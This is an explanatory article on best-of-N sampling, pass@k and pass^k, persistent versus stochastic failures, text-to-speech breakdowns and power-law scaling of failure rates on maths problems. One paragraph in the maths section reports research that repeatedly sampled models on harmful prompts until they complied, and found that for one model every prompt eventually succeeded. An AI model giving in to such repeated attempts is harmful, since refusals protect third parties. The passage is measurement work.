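# Persistent failures in generative model outputs: why more samples do not remove them

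## How repeated sampling removes some failures and leaves others

A generative model is a program that learns from examples to produce new material of the same kind, such as text, computer code, speech or predicted protein shapes. Most of these models give a different output each time they run on the same input, so developers run a model several times and keep the best result. This works very well on some failures and barely at all on others.

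A *sample*, or candidate, is one output drawn from a model for a given input, and the *sampling budget* N is the number of samples drawn per input. A *stochastic failure* occurs on an input where the model often succeeds, so a few more samples usually remove it. A *persistent failure* recurs in nearly every sample for an input, or remains after one of the samples is chosen, so more sampling removes it slowly or never. A single bad output could be either kind, so telling them apart takes repeated runs and some elementary probability.

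### Why the same input gives different outputs

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A decoder then picks the next token, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities. A setting called temperature makes the weights more or less even. Each chosen token becomes part of the context for all later ones, so a different early draw can lead to a different line of reasoning and a different answer. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats the whole process as a single probability distribution over complete outputs. The model, the prompt and the decoding settings determine that distribution, and each run draws from it once.

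Some of the variation between samples is unintended. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists limited floating-point precision and concurrency in the serving system as sources of variation, along with random decoding. Even greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, may produce different outputs from the same prompt, because rounding depends on the number format, the low-level code and how the server batches requests. If two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the two runs diverge from there.

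For a fixed model and fixed settings, every input has a *per-input success rate* p, the probability that a single sample for that input is acceptable. Estimating p requires repeated sampling.

### Best-of-N and three ways of counting success

*Best-of-N* means drawing N samples and keeping the one that a *selector* scores highest. The selector might be a test suite that runs generated code, a reward model (a second model trained to rate answers), a confidence score computed from the generator's own probabilities, or a vote among the answers. *Oracle selection* means selecting samples by checking them against the known right answer. That answer is rarely available in real use, but oracle selection gives the upper limit on what any selector could achieve with the same samples. It also separates failures to generate a right answer from failures to select one.

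Researchers summarise repeated runs with three measures. *pass@1* is the share of inputs that a single sample solves, which is the average of p. *pass@k*, also called coverage, is the share that at least one of k samples solves. *pass^k* is the probability that all k samples for an input succeed, averaged over inputs. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for agents that deal with users and call software tools, introduced pass^k. It argued that pass@k suits tasks like coding, where tests can identify a good attempt, while customer service needs every attempt to succeed.

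To estimate pass^k and pass@k, suppose c of an input's n trials succeed. If k of the n trials are picked at random, the chance that all of them are successes is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The chance that at least one is a success is 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k). With 10 successes in 20 trials and k = 2, the first chance is 45/190, or about 24%, and the second is about 76%. Averaging the first over inputs gives pass^k, and averaging the second gives pass@k.

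The three measures can differ widely. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. The open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B had a pass@1 of 51.70%, a pass@20 of 89.35% and a pass^20 of 10.93%. If every task were equally hard for the model, with p = 0.517, pass@20 would be 100% to several decimal places and pass^20 would be about two in a million. The actual figures are far from both, so p must vary a lot from task to task.

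Claude Opus 5's success rate also varied widely across tasks. Its pass@1 was 66.50%, so if all tasks were equally difficult, it would have succeeded on all 20 tries for only about 0.03% of them. Its actual pass^20 was 47.53%, and its average success rate on the remaining tasks was about 36%. Its lead over Qwen in pass@1 therefore comes largely from tasks that it gets right every time.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) interprets a low pass^k relative to pass@k as a sign that success depends heavily on random exploration. It also criticizes the many papers that report only pass@1, often from a single run. A single run gives one success or failure per input, which isn't enough to distinguish a model that fails occasionally on every input from one that always fails on the same inputs.

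### Two kinds of bimodality

*Bimodal* means having two peaks, and the word turns up in this subject with two meanings that are easy to run together.

For a single input, some models' outputs are either good or broken, with little in between. *Reliable Neural-Codec Text-to-Speech by ASR Self-Verification and Distillation* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) describes speech models that render most sentences cleanly but sometimes emit silence, stop early or loop on a syllable.

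Best-of-N handles this kind efficiently. If one sample has probability F(q) of falling below quality q, the best of N independent samples falls below q with probability F(q)^N, because all N must do so. When q lies in the gap between the two peaks, F(q) equals the weight w of the bad mode, so all N samples are bad with probability w^N. For w = 0.3, that is 30% with one sample, 9% with two and 0.24% with five. After that, extra samples mostly yield slightly better outputs within the good mode, a much smaller gain than avoiding the bad one.

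The other meaning concerns success rates across inputs, with p near one for many inputs, near zero for many others, and in between for relatively few. Hariri and colleagues collected 80 responses to each of 3,600 graduate-level questions from the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b at its high reasoning setting. All 80 responses were wrong on 650 questions and right on 341. If every number of correct responses from 0 to 80 had been equally common, each would have occurred on about 44 questions, so the results clearly cluster at both ends. But the model answered the other 2,609 questions correctly in some responses and incorrectly in others, so a strict division into solvable and unsolvable questions would misdescribe it.

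A model can show either kind of bimodality without the other. It can fail on about half of its samples for every input, or it can always fail on a fifth of the inputs and always succeed on the rest.

### The failure rate after N samples

With oracle selection, best-of-N fails on an input only if every sample fails. The samples are independent once the input is fixed, so this happens with probability (1 − p)^N. Averaging over inputs gives the central formula:

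**failure rate after N samples = average over inputs of (1 − p)^N**

The expected share of problems still unsolved after N attempts is one minus pass@N. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, and Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, both write this share as an integral over the distribution of p, the probability that a single attempt solves a given problem. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues also checked on 128 mathematics problems that the failure rate on each problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, as (1 − p)^N requires.

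As N grows without limit, (1 − p)^N goes to zero for any input with p above zero and stays at one for any input with p = 0. Its average over inputs therefore tends to the share of inputs with p exactly zero. This share is the *failure floor* under oracle selection, and Wang and colleagues define the same limit as the fraction of inputs that remain unsolved. How fast the average approaches the floor depends on the inputs with small but positive p. If there are many of these, the decline can follow a slow power law.

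Three hypothetical models each receive 100 inputs. Model A has p = 0.8 on all of them. Model B has p = 1 on 80 inputs and p = 0 on the other 20. Model C has p = 1 on 80 inputs and p = 0.01 on the other 20. The table gives the failure rate under oracle selection and, in the last column, pass^5.

| Model | 1 sample | 2 samples | 5 samples | 100 samples | 1,000 samples | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
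| A | 20% | 4% | 0.03% | practically 0 | practically 0 | 33% |
| B | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| C | 19.8% | 19.6% | 19.0% | 7.3% | 0.0009% | 80% |

A, B and C have about equal pass@1. A's failures are all stochastic, and five samples nearly eliminate them. B's failures are all persistent, so its failure rate has a floor of 20%. C's floor is zero, but C is hard to distinguish from B at any number of samples a user is likely to draw for an ordinary request. C needs 299 samples per input to bring its overall failure rate down to 1%.

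The comparison changes when a system returns a single output without selection. A fails one time in five on any request, and asking again usually fixes it. B always succeeds on 80 kinds of request and always fails on the other 20, however many times the user asks. Which is worse depends on the application. B is much more dependable as measured by pass^5, and operators can route its 20 bad inputs elsewhere if they can identify them in advance. They can't do this for A, because its failures don't depend on the input.

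As in the example, any spread in p around a given average raises the best-of-N failure rate for two or more samples, because (1 − p)^N is convex in p. Spread also raises pass^k, because p^k is convex too. Among models with the same pass@1, the one with uniform p therefore gains the most from retries and has the lowest pass^k.

### Why independent samples fail together

A and B both fail on 20% of single outputs, but two samples fail together 4% of the time for A and 20% of the time for B. Multiplying the single-output failure rate by itself therefore underestimates B's joint failure rate by a factor of five, although it is correct for A.

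Write f = 1 − p for the failure rate on one input. Two samples on that input both fail with probability f². Over a randomly chosen input, the probability is the average of f², and the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance. Since f and p have the same variance,

**probability that two samples both fail = (mean failure rate)² + Var(p)**

For A, the variance is zero, so the result is 0.04. For B, the variance is 0.16, so the result is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. For C, the result is about 0.196.

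This result predates language models and comes from work on redundant software, where several teams write the same program independently in the hope that their bugs won't coincide. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved that the versions fail independently only if every input is equally hard, apart from inputs with zero probability of occurring. Popov and Littlewood (2004) give the clearest derivation in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*. Two independently written programs fail independently on a fixed input, but generally not on a random one. The same algebra applies if samples from a model replace the teams' programs.

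Dividing by the mean failure rate gives the probability that a second sample fails given that the first failed: mean failure rate + Var(p) / mean failure rate. This is 0.2 for A, 1 for B and 0.99 for C. The first failure is evidence that the input is hard, but it does not affect the second sample.

That affects how to divide a limited number of attempts among many problems. Meir and colleagues compare retrying each problem until it is solved with a rule they call Reset-and-Discard, which tries each unsolved problem once per round. They prove that Reset-and-Discard solves the most distinct problems for a given number of attempts, however difficulty is distributed. In Model C, with 100 attempts, one pass over all the inputs solves about 80. Retrying each input until success solves about 8 on average, because the first hard input tends to use up most of the attempts.

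### No success in n tries

If an input has success rate p, one success proves that p is above zero, but no finite run of failures proves that p is zero, because n tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, which is positive for any p below one. A run of failures does limit how large p can plausibly be. The largest p that gives n straight failures at least a 5% chance satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This result is called the *rule of three*, and it makes 3/n an approximate 95% upper bound on p after n tries with no successes.

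Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, gave the rule to surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero, and recommended it for n above 30. Fewer tries require the exact calculation, by which three failures in a row are compatible with a p of up to 63%.

For each of the 650 questions that gpt-oss never got right in 80 responses, the upper bound on the success rate is about 3.7%. Most of them presumably have a lower rate, since only one in twenty questions with a 3.7% rate would go 80 tries without a success. A rate of 1% is much harder to exclude, because 45% of questions at that rate would show no success in 80 tries. So some of these questions may be like B's hard inputs and others like C's, and the counts can't show which are which. Schaeffer and colleagues run into the same limit, since n samples can't resolve success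 rates between 0 and 1/n. They fit an assumed distribution to the whole set of problems, which helps to forecast the average but doesn't determine the rate for any individual problem.

The rule also bounds the failure rate when no failures have appeared. The variance formula matters here because n has to count independent trials. Asaria and colleagues found no failures in best-of-2 speech generation on a standard corpus and reported an upper bound of 3/360, or 0.8%. Their test had 120 sentences with three generations each. Generations of the same sentence share one p, and their formula for the best-of-N failure rate averages over sentences. Counting sentences gives 3/120, or 2.5%, which seems to me the safer figure.

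### Three routes to a persistent failure

The formula for (1 − p)^N assumes an oracle. Real selectors make mistakes, so a failure can persist in three ways:

- the model produces no good candidate within the budget, because p is zero or very small;
- it produces a good candidate, but the selector scores a bad one higher;
- it produces a good candidate, but a wrong answer gets more votes.

Hariri and colleagues measured all three kinds of failure on the same outputs, so their sizes are comparable. They took 80 responses from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 to each of 120 competition mathematics questions. At least one response was right on 110 questions, and the other 10 had no correct response to choose. Choosing the most common answer gave the right result on 94 questions, so wrong answers outvoted a right one on 16. Choosing the response with the highest average log-probability per token, a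 measure of the model's confidence, succeeded on only 79 and missed an available correct response on 31. Its accuracy of 65.83% was below the 75.56% of a single response taken at random, so drawing more samples made the system worse with this selector.

A better selector narrows the gap between generating a correct response and selecting one, but does not close it. On 186 newer competition problems, Hariri and colleagues used a language model to score each response without access to the correct answer. For gpt-oss-20b at medium effort, at least one of the 80 responses was correct on 91.94% of problems, and the selected response was correct on 75.81%. The model had therefore generated a correct response for two thirds of the problems where the selected response was wrong.

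Drawing more samples reduces the share of inputs without a good candidate, at a rate that depends on the distribution of p. It doesn't correct errors in how the final answer is selected. A selector that accepts bad candidates (false positives) can itself limit performance, however many samples are drawn, and a vote over many samples converges on the model's most common answer, even if that answer is wrong.

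## Speech synthesis: random breakdowns and words the model cannot say

A text-to-speech model turns written text into audio, and many recent ones generate the audio one token at a time, as a language model generates text. *Llasa* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple example, a family of open models. A neural codec converts recorded speech into 50 tokens per second, each with one of 65,536 possible values. A language model then trains on sequences of a text followed by the speech tokens of its recording. Given a new text, it samples speech tokens until it produces an end marker, and the codec turns the tokens back into sound. A ten-second sentence therefore takes about 500 random draws.

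### How speech models break down

This design doesn't force the model to go through the text in order. Wang, Du and colleagues (2025) found in *Eliminating stability hallucinations in LLM-based TTS models via attention guidance* that a few internal components of CosyVoice2, another open model, learn to track which part of the text comes next. When the tracking goes wrong, the model can skip a passage, repeat one, or never stop. Its word error rate was 1.9% on ordinary texts and 13.6% on hard ones, so the chance of errors depends a lot on the input.

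Asaria and colleagues list four kinds of failure in Llasa: silence or an early stop, loops on a syllable, invented content (such as a short unrelated phrase in place of a tongue-twister) and mispronounced rare words. Long silences may come partly from the tokens. *KALL-E* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that neighbouring tokens are very similar at high token rates, which can lead a model to continue a silence or a noise for a long time.

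One unlucky token draw may be enough to start a breakdown. In *Experience-Calibrated Contrastive Decoding for Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based Text-to-Speech*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran CosyVoice2 with and without the text and compared the log-probabilities of each chosen token to measure how strongly the text supported that choice. This support averaged 1.01 just before the first error in an utterance, against 1.24 just before the correct character that preceded it. Within the erroneous characters, support was back to normal (1.13, against 1.10 in correct ones), but by then the model was continuing from speech that no longer matched the text. The timings are approximate and the comparison doesn't establish cause. Still, a single bad draw would explain why running the model again so often helps, since a new run will probably avoid that draw. Boosting the tokens that the text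 supports, with no retraining, cut Llasa's character error rate on hard Chinese texts from 26.3% to 14.3%.

Making the sampling less random is a less reliable fix. In the same experiments, a lower temperature reduced CosyVoice2's errors in Chinese but raised its English word error rate from 2.98% to 4.35%. Very conservative sampling can also cause a model to get stuck in a loop. The small speech model *MARS6* (2025) starts with conservative sampling, checks whether the audio is unrealistically short, and if so samples again with more randomness.

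### Best-of-N on four speech models

Asaria and colleagues measured how many breakdowns survive repeated sampling. They transcribed every output with Whisper, a speech-recognition model, and counted a catastrophic failure if any of these held:

- the output had fewer than 25 speech tokens, which is half a second for Llasa;
- the transcript had at most one word;
- the word error rate was above 0.5.

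The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the length of the target text. With a threshold of 0.5, a twenty-word sentence with one mispronounced word passes easily, so a low failure rate means few breakdowns but is weak evidence that individual words are correct. The main results exclude numbers and dates because Whisper may write digits where the text has words.

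The hard set had 26 handwritten prompts, a mix of ordinary sentences, long sentences and tongue-twisters, with six outputs per prompt. The standard set had 120 sentences from LibriSpeech, a corpus of audiobook recordings, with three outputs per sentence. Llasa-1B ran on both sets, and Orpheus-3B, CSM-1B and Llasa-3B ran only on the standard set. The table gives the published share of prompts on which all N outputs failed, and the number of prompts each share implies.

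| Model and prompts | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llasa-1B, hard set | 0.269 (7 of 26) | 0.154 (4) | 0.038 (1) | none |
| Llasa-1B, LibriSpeech | 0.058 (7 of 120) | none | none | not run |
| Orpheus-3B, LibriSpeech | 0.008 (1 of 120) | none | none | not run |
| CSM-1B, LibriSpeech | 0.017 (2 of 120) | none | none | not run |
| Llasa-3B, LibriSpeech | 0.108 (13 of 120) | 0.042 (5) | 0.033 (4) | not run |

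On three of the four models, a second sample removed every observed failure on ordinary prose. But these zeros are weaker evidence than they appear. The published formula divides by the number of prompts, and every rate in the table matches a whole number of prompts, so the rule of three should also count prompts. That change raised the LibriSpeech bound to 2.5% in the previous section. On the hard set, it raises the bound from the published 1.9% (3/156) to about 11% (3/26), so roughly one in nine such prompts could fail on all four tries.

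The hard-set curve also hints that the prompts differ in difficulty. If every prompt failed at the same rate of 0.269, two samples would both fail on 0.072 of prompts, or about 1.9 of the 26, but both failed on four. Four or more would occur by chance about 12% of the time, so this is weak evidence on its own. A separate evaluation on the hard set found 31 failures in 156 single outputs, a rate of 0.199. At that rate, the expected number is about one, and the chance of four or more is only about 2%. The prompts therefore probably differ in difficulty, but all four that failed twice gave an acceptable output within two more tries.

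Llasa-3B's failures, by contrast, clearly cluster on a few sentences. If every prompt had the same failure rate, its 13 initial failures would shrink to 1.4 at N = 2 and 0.15 at N = 3, but five remained at N = 2 and four at N = 3. Asaria and colleagues caution that they ran this model with a limit of 1,024 new tokens, tighter than the limit for Llasa-1B, and that this could cut off long outputs. At 50 tokens per second, the limit allows about 20 seconds of speech and would cut off a longer reading on every try, so the setting could produce what looks like a persistent failure of the model.

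I doubt that truncation is the whole explanation, though. A sentence counts as a catastrophic failure through missing words alone only if it loses more than half its words. At a steady pace, such a sentence would take over 40 seconds to read in full, but LibriSpeech recordings last at most about 35. Slow speech, long pauses or other errors would also have to contribute, and finding out whether they do would require a rerun with a higher limit.

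### A selector that knows the target text

Asaria and colleagues call their selector an oracle because it compares each transcript with the target text, and they treat the best-of-N figures as an upper limit on what a real system could achieve. This seems too pessimistic in one respect, since a speech system always has the target text as its input. Yu and Kang (2026), in *Best-of-N TTS Evaluation is Confounded by ASR Family Alignment*, describe selection by transcript as the standard remedy for word errors.

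The better reason for caution is that Whisper both selected and graded the outputs. Yu and Kang measured how much this can matter, using three candidates from F5-TTS, a speech model of a different design, for each of 1,127 sentences. They calculated each selector's improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible with those candidates under the same grader. A Whisper-type selector achieved 26% when a Whisper model graded the results and 18% when a recognizer from the unrelated wav2vec family did. A wav2vec selector achieved only 8% under the Whisper grader. Any recognizer should detect silence or a looped syllable, so I expect this bias to affect catastrophic failures less than errors in single words.

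Errors in single words also shrink more slowly. Even choosing the best of three candidates by the grader's own score reduced F5-TTS's word error rate only from 2.04% to 1.42%. Ye and colleagues used a larger search, which cut Llasa-8B's error rate on hard Chinese texts from 11.09% to 4.38%. Splitting texts longer than 100 characters then lowered it to 3.12%, so input length caused some of the errors that remained after selection.

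### Training a model on its own best samples

Best-of-4 takes four times as much computation as generating a single output. To avoid the extra computation, Asaria and colleagues sampled several outputs for each of a separate set of training prompts, kept the one with the best transcript, and fine-tuned the model on the kept outputs. This is a form of *distillation*, so a single output from the new model should resemble a selected output from the old one.

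On the hard set, failures in single outputs of Llasa-1B fell from 31 of 156 (0.199) to 15 (0.096). Direct preference optimization, a variant that also trains the model away from a rejected sample, left 13 (0.083), too close to 15 to show a difference. Three rounds of sampling and retraining left one or two failures in 78 outputs, but these were the lowest of many results on a smaller test, so they probably overstate the method's benefit.

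The method makes the model more likely to produce good outputs it already produces some of the time, so it can't help when none of the samples is good and helps little when nearly all of them are. Asaria and colleagues use the second limit to explain why Llasa-1B didn't improve on LibriSpeech, where its failure rate stayed at 0.058. I don't find this convincing, because a second sample removed every observed failure on the same corpus, so there was room to improve. Either the training didn't transfer to ordinary prose or the test was too small to detect the gain.

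Two models got slightly worse on LibriSpeech after distillation. Orpheus-3B went from 0.008 to 0.033 and Llasa-3B from 0.108 to 0.142. If these rates are fractions of the 120 prompts, the counts rose from 1 to 4 and from 13 to 17. Both increases are small and each comes from a single training run, so chance could account for them.

Other work supports the idea that models can often already produce good outputs. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based TTS Models via Distribution Alignment Using GFlowNets*, trained CosyVoice2 to favour whole sequences to which it already assigned high probability, without using a recognizer to pick them. With plain random sampling, this more than halved the error rate on hard texts. Pushing the training too far caused a different breakdown, in which the model ended its audio early.

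### Rare words

Asaria and colleagues regard rare words such as *otorhinolaryngologist* as a limit on what the model can do. Only 2 of 10 rare-word prompts gave a faithful output within three tries, and they describe these as failures that "sampling provably cannot fix". Three tries can't prove that, because the same result could come from two easy prompts and eight impossible ones, or from ten prompts that each have a 7% chance of success per try. In the second case, about 30 tries would be enough for nine of the ten prompts to succeed.

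Some of the eight may not have been failures of the speech model. Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) examined this possibility with other speech models in *Measuring the Verifier's Floor*. They found that a version of Whisper missed 32% of very rare words in LibriSpeech recordings of human readers. They then generated eight versions of each sentence with F5-TTS and counted a word as correct if any of three recognizers transcribed it in any version. This lowered the apparent error on very rare words from 10.1% with one recognizer to 3.4%.

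Rare words were still the hardest, with 10 errors in 298 very rare words and none in 7,889 common ones. Some of the errors were probably spelling variants, such as *Bessie* for *Bessy*. Others look like real mispronunciations. All three recognizers mistranscribed *Phoebe* in all eight versions, usually as something like "fuby".

Recognizers can also miss errors. In *ASR-Roundtrip Evaluation Can Mask Context- and Convention-Dependent Reading Errors*, Luo and Wan (2026) found that in Chinese news a recognizer may transcribe the expected text even when listeners heard a wrong reading. A selector that relies on a recognizer can therefore reject good samples and accept bad ones.

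The best evidence that some mispronunciations persist comes from Japanese, where the reading of a written character depends on the characters around it. *Quantifying and Bridging the Spoken–Written Vocabulary Gap in Japanese TTS* (Asano, Kubo and Kuroki, 2026) tested 5,050 words in three sentences each. The base model, a version of Qwen3-TTS, misread the word in 17.4% of sentences. If those errors had been random, about 27 words would have been misread in all three sentences, but 500 were. The test used different sentences rather than repeated samples of one, but the errors plainly depend on the word.

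More ordinary speech did little to fix this. Fine-tuning on 215,000 hours of podcasts raised accuracy from 41% to 50% on words absent from the podcast transcripts. Ye and colleagues had similarly found that broader data helps with rare Chinese characters, but a larger model hardly does. In a pilot experiment by Asano and colleagues, accuracy on difficult words levelled off only after about 500 examples of each word, far more than everyday speech provides.

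The examples came from a second model, a teacher that receives the correct reading alongside the text. It generated 139,000 hours of speech containing words that the base model misread. After training on this speech and the podcasts, a model that sees only plain text reached 89% on the absent words, and the number of words it got wrong in all three sentences fell to 28.

"Cannot say" is a little misleading for many of these words, because the models tested in *SpeechSplice* (Kurihara, Ukita and colleagues, 2026) could produce the right sounds once they had the reading. *SpeechSplice* corrected pronunciations without training by replacing part of a model's internal representation of the text, and listeners identified the intended reading in 98.6% to 100% of judgments. Distillation from a model's own samples can't supply a reading that never appears in them, whereas the Japanese teacher had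 the reading from the start.

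## Maths and coding problems: failures that shrink, but slowly

Most of the speech experiments drew fewer than ten samples per prompt, too few to show how failure rates change over many samples. Maths and coding problems allow far more samples, because a program can compare each final answer with a key or run a test suite on each piece of code.

### Ten thousand tries per problem

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave a range of models, now long out of date, up to 10,000 attempts at each problem and measured coverage. They stopped at 250 attempts on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues from software projects on GitHub, because each attempt was a whole session of reading and editing code.

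| Model and benchmark | 1 sample | Many samples |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250 samples) |
| Gemma-2B, CodeContests (competitive programming) | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000) |
| Pythia-160M, MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.27% | 57% (10,000) |
| All eight Pythia models, CodeContests | 0% | 0% (10,000) |

The 56% on SWE-bench Lite was higher than the 43% solved by the best single-attempt system of the time. Coverage rose steadily with the number of samples for almost every model. The exception was the Pythia models on programming problems, and Brown and colleagues suspect that these models had seen too little code in training.

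In mathematics, coverage counts any correct final answer, even a guess. To see how much this mattered, Brown and colleagues read 105 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's correct solutions to grade-school problems and judged the reasoning sound in over 90% of them. They didn't check Pythia-160M's solutions on MATH this way. A very small model that gets an answer right once in thousands of attempts may well be guessing, so Pythia's 57% coverage is weaker evidence of mathematical ability.

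One failure in these runs came from an error in the benchmark's answer key. Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved all but one of 128 grade-school problems within 10,000 attempts. The exception was a question about a gambler's average loss over three races. The correct answer is $3.50, but the key had $3. An attempt counts as correct only if it makes a mistake that leads to $3, so more samples from a good model hardly help.

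### Exponential on each problem, a power law on average

Llama-3-8B-Instruct left 17.1% of MATH problems unsolved after 100 samples and 1.6% after 10,000, an 11-fold reduction for 100 times as many samples. If all the problems had been equally hard, 200 samples would have left 2.9% unsolved and 300 would have left 0.5%.

The measured curves often follow a power law instead, in which multiplying the number of samples by a given factor always divides the failures by the same amount. Schaeffer and colleagues set out to explain why. They confirmed that failures on each individual problem fall exponentially, yet the average over problems falls far more slowly.

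How fast the average failure rate falls depends on how many problems have a success rate p close to zero. After N samples, a model has solved nearly all the problems with p well above 1/N and almost none with p well below it, so the remaining failures are roughly the problems with p below 1/N. As N grows, the average therefore falls roughly in step with the size of this group.

Suppose that, for small p, the density of success rates across problems is about c × p^(a−1), where c and a are positive constants. With a = 1 the density is flat near zero. With a below 1 it rises towards zero, which means a large supply of very hard problems. The derivation in Meir and colleagues then takes four steps:

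1. The failure rate after N samples is the integral of (1 − p)^N × c × p^(a−1) over p.
2. For large N, only small values of p contribute, and for these (1 − p)^N is close to e^(−pN).
3. Substituting z = pN turns p^(a−1) dp into N^(−a) × z^(a−1) dz, so N moves outside the integral.
4. The integral of z^(a−1) × e^(−z) from zero to infinity is the gamma function Γ(a), a fixed number for any given a.

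The result is

**failure rate after N samples ≈ c × Γ(a) × N^(−a)**

Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that under mild conditions an average follows a power law with exponent a only if the density has this form near zero.

With a = 0.3, doubling the number of samples multiplies the failure rate by 2^(−0.3), so 81% of the failures remain. Halving the failure rate takes about ten times as many samples (2^(1/0.3)). A model that leaves 20% of problems unsolved after 100 samples would need about 2.2 million samples to get down to 1%.

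Exponents below 1 are more common for language models, according to Meir and colleagues. For such exponents, the average number of attempts needed to solve a randomly chosen problem is infinite, because the hardest problems take so long. If a system works on each problem until it succeeds and a = 0.3, doubling its total budget yields only 23% more solved problems. Under the Reset-and-Discard rule, which tries every unsolved problem once per round, the number of solved problems grows in proportion to the budget as long as new problems remain.

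### Where the power law stops

Under a pure power law, the failure rate keeps falling toward zero as samples are added. If the model has no chance of solving some problems (p = 0), the failure rate can't fall below their share of the set, and the power law describes only the failures above that floor. The table compares three hypothetical sets of problems, each with 20% unsolved after 100 samples.

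| Samples | All problems equally hard | Power law, a = 0.3 | Power law, a = 0.3, above a 5% floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 200 | 4% | 16.2% | 17.2% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 0 | 1.3% | 5.9% |

The last two columns are hard to tell apart in practice. Between 100 and 1,000 samples, the curve with the floor looks just like a power law with an exponent of 0.2 and no floor. Only a much longer run would show it flattening.

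Failures can also shrink faster than a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues analysed repeated attempts to make several models comply with 159 harmful prompts, counting compliance as success. For most of the models, the average across prompts followed a power law. For Llama 3 8B Instruction Tuned, the share of prompts that had not yet worked fell faster than any power law. Every prompt had succeeded within the sampling budget, so no group of prompts with success rates near zero slowed the decline.

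Something similar must happen on any finite benchmark once N is far above 1/p for its hardest solvable problem. The power law describes the long range of N below that point.

Schaeffer and colleagues base their forecasts on a fitted distribution. On synthetic data, this method estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the error of a direct fit to the failure curve. But it can't detect a floor, because there are too few samples to tell very low success rates from zero.

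### Zero correct answers out of 128

A model often has a small chance of solving a problem that it has failed on every attempt so far. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct 128 times on each problem in a large mathematics collection and set aside 1,000 problems that it got wrong every time. They then drew 1,280 fresh samples for each of these problems and used them to estimate that another 128 samples per problem would solve about 19.5% of the set.

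Drawing 128 more samples after 128 failures doubles N, and a power law with a = 0.3 predicts that doubling N removes 19% of the failures. An exponent of 0.31 reproduces the measured figure. It also predicts that a single fresh sample succeeds 0.24% of the time and that 64 fresh samples solve 11.9% of the problems, close to the measured 0.23% and 11.35%. This agreement doesn't exclude a floor. If half of the 1,000 problems had p = 0 and the rest followed a steeper power law, the predictions would be 0.28% and 12.5%, which are also fairly close to the measured values.

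The grading may be a weak point, because a language model compared each answer with the key and small error rates add up over many tries. A judge that wrongly accepted one answer in a thousand would make 12% of impossible problems look solved after 128 samples. But evenly spread errors can't explain the whole result. At 0.23% per sample, they would have made about 25% of the problems look solved, so the actual successes must cluster on some of them.

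With fewer samples, models often fail every attempt at a question. In *LatentRevise* (2026), Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct failed all 32 attempts on 46.6% of a set of training questions, and Qwen3-8B-Base failed all 32 on 25.8%. Developers often drop such questions from training because the model has no successes of its own to learn from, but it is probably capable of solving many of them.

Selecting problems that a system has already solved causes the opposite error, making its accuracy look too high. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) examined eight problems that one system had solved at least once in 16 tries and that two other models had never solved. The system's accuracy was 9.4% in the 16 tries used to select the problems, but 3.6% over 256 samples.

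### Better samples instead of more samples

Zhou, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Hard or Just Unreached?*, argue that random sampling keeps missing some problems that a model can solve. They drew six samples per problem from four open-weight models on two sets of mathematics problems. They then ran each model six more times, without random sampling, on the problems that all six samples had missed. One was an ordinary greedy run. In the other five, they overwrote a single internal activation vector just before the answer began, for example with zeros or random numbers. The six runs together solved between 10.3% and 22.9% of the missed problems, while the greedy run alone solved at most 6%.

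Six more ordinary samples might have done just as well, since with an exponent of 0.3 they would have solved about 19% of the missed problems. On a multiple-choice benchmark in the same work, three extra samples from one model solved 45 of the 322 questions that the first six had missed. The most direct comparison replaced one sample with an edited run at the same total budget, and this solved only 1.7 more problems per 1,000 on average. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can solve a problem after six failures, but weak evidence that sampling in particular caused those failures. Even after eight deterministic runs, 66% to 88% of the missed problems remained unsolved.

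Labiad and colleagues had more success by giving the model different ideas to try. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reads the problem and lists up to ten concepts, such as a useful substitution or a theorem that might apply. The 32B model then receives one concept as a hint in each of its 128 attempts, which are divided evenly among the concepts. The researchers trained only the small model, using reinforcement learning with a reward equal to the larger model's success rate when given the best concept in the list.

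| Hints given to the 32B model | Share of the 1,000 problems solved in 128 attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 19.0% |
| Generic advice, such as "work backwards" | 22.6% |
| Trained model's concepts for a different problem | 23.9% |
| Concepts from the untrained 7B model | 28.9% |
| Concepts from the untrained 32B model | 33.8% |
| Concepts from the trained 7B model | 39.2% |

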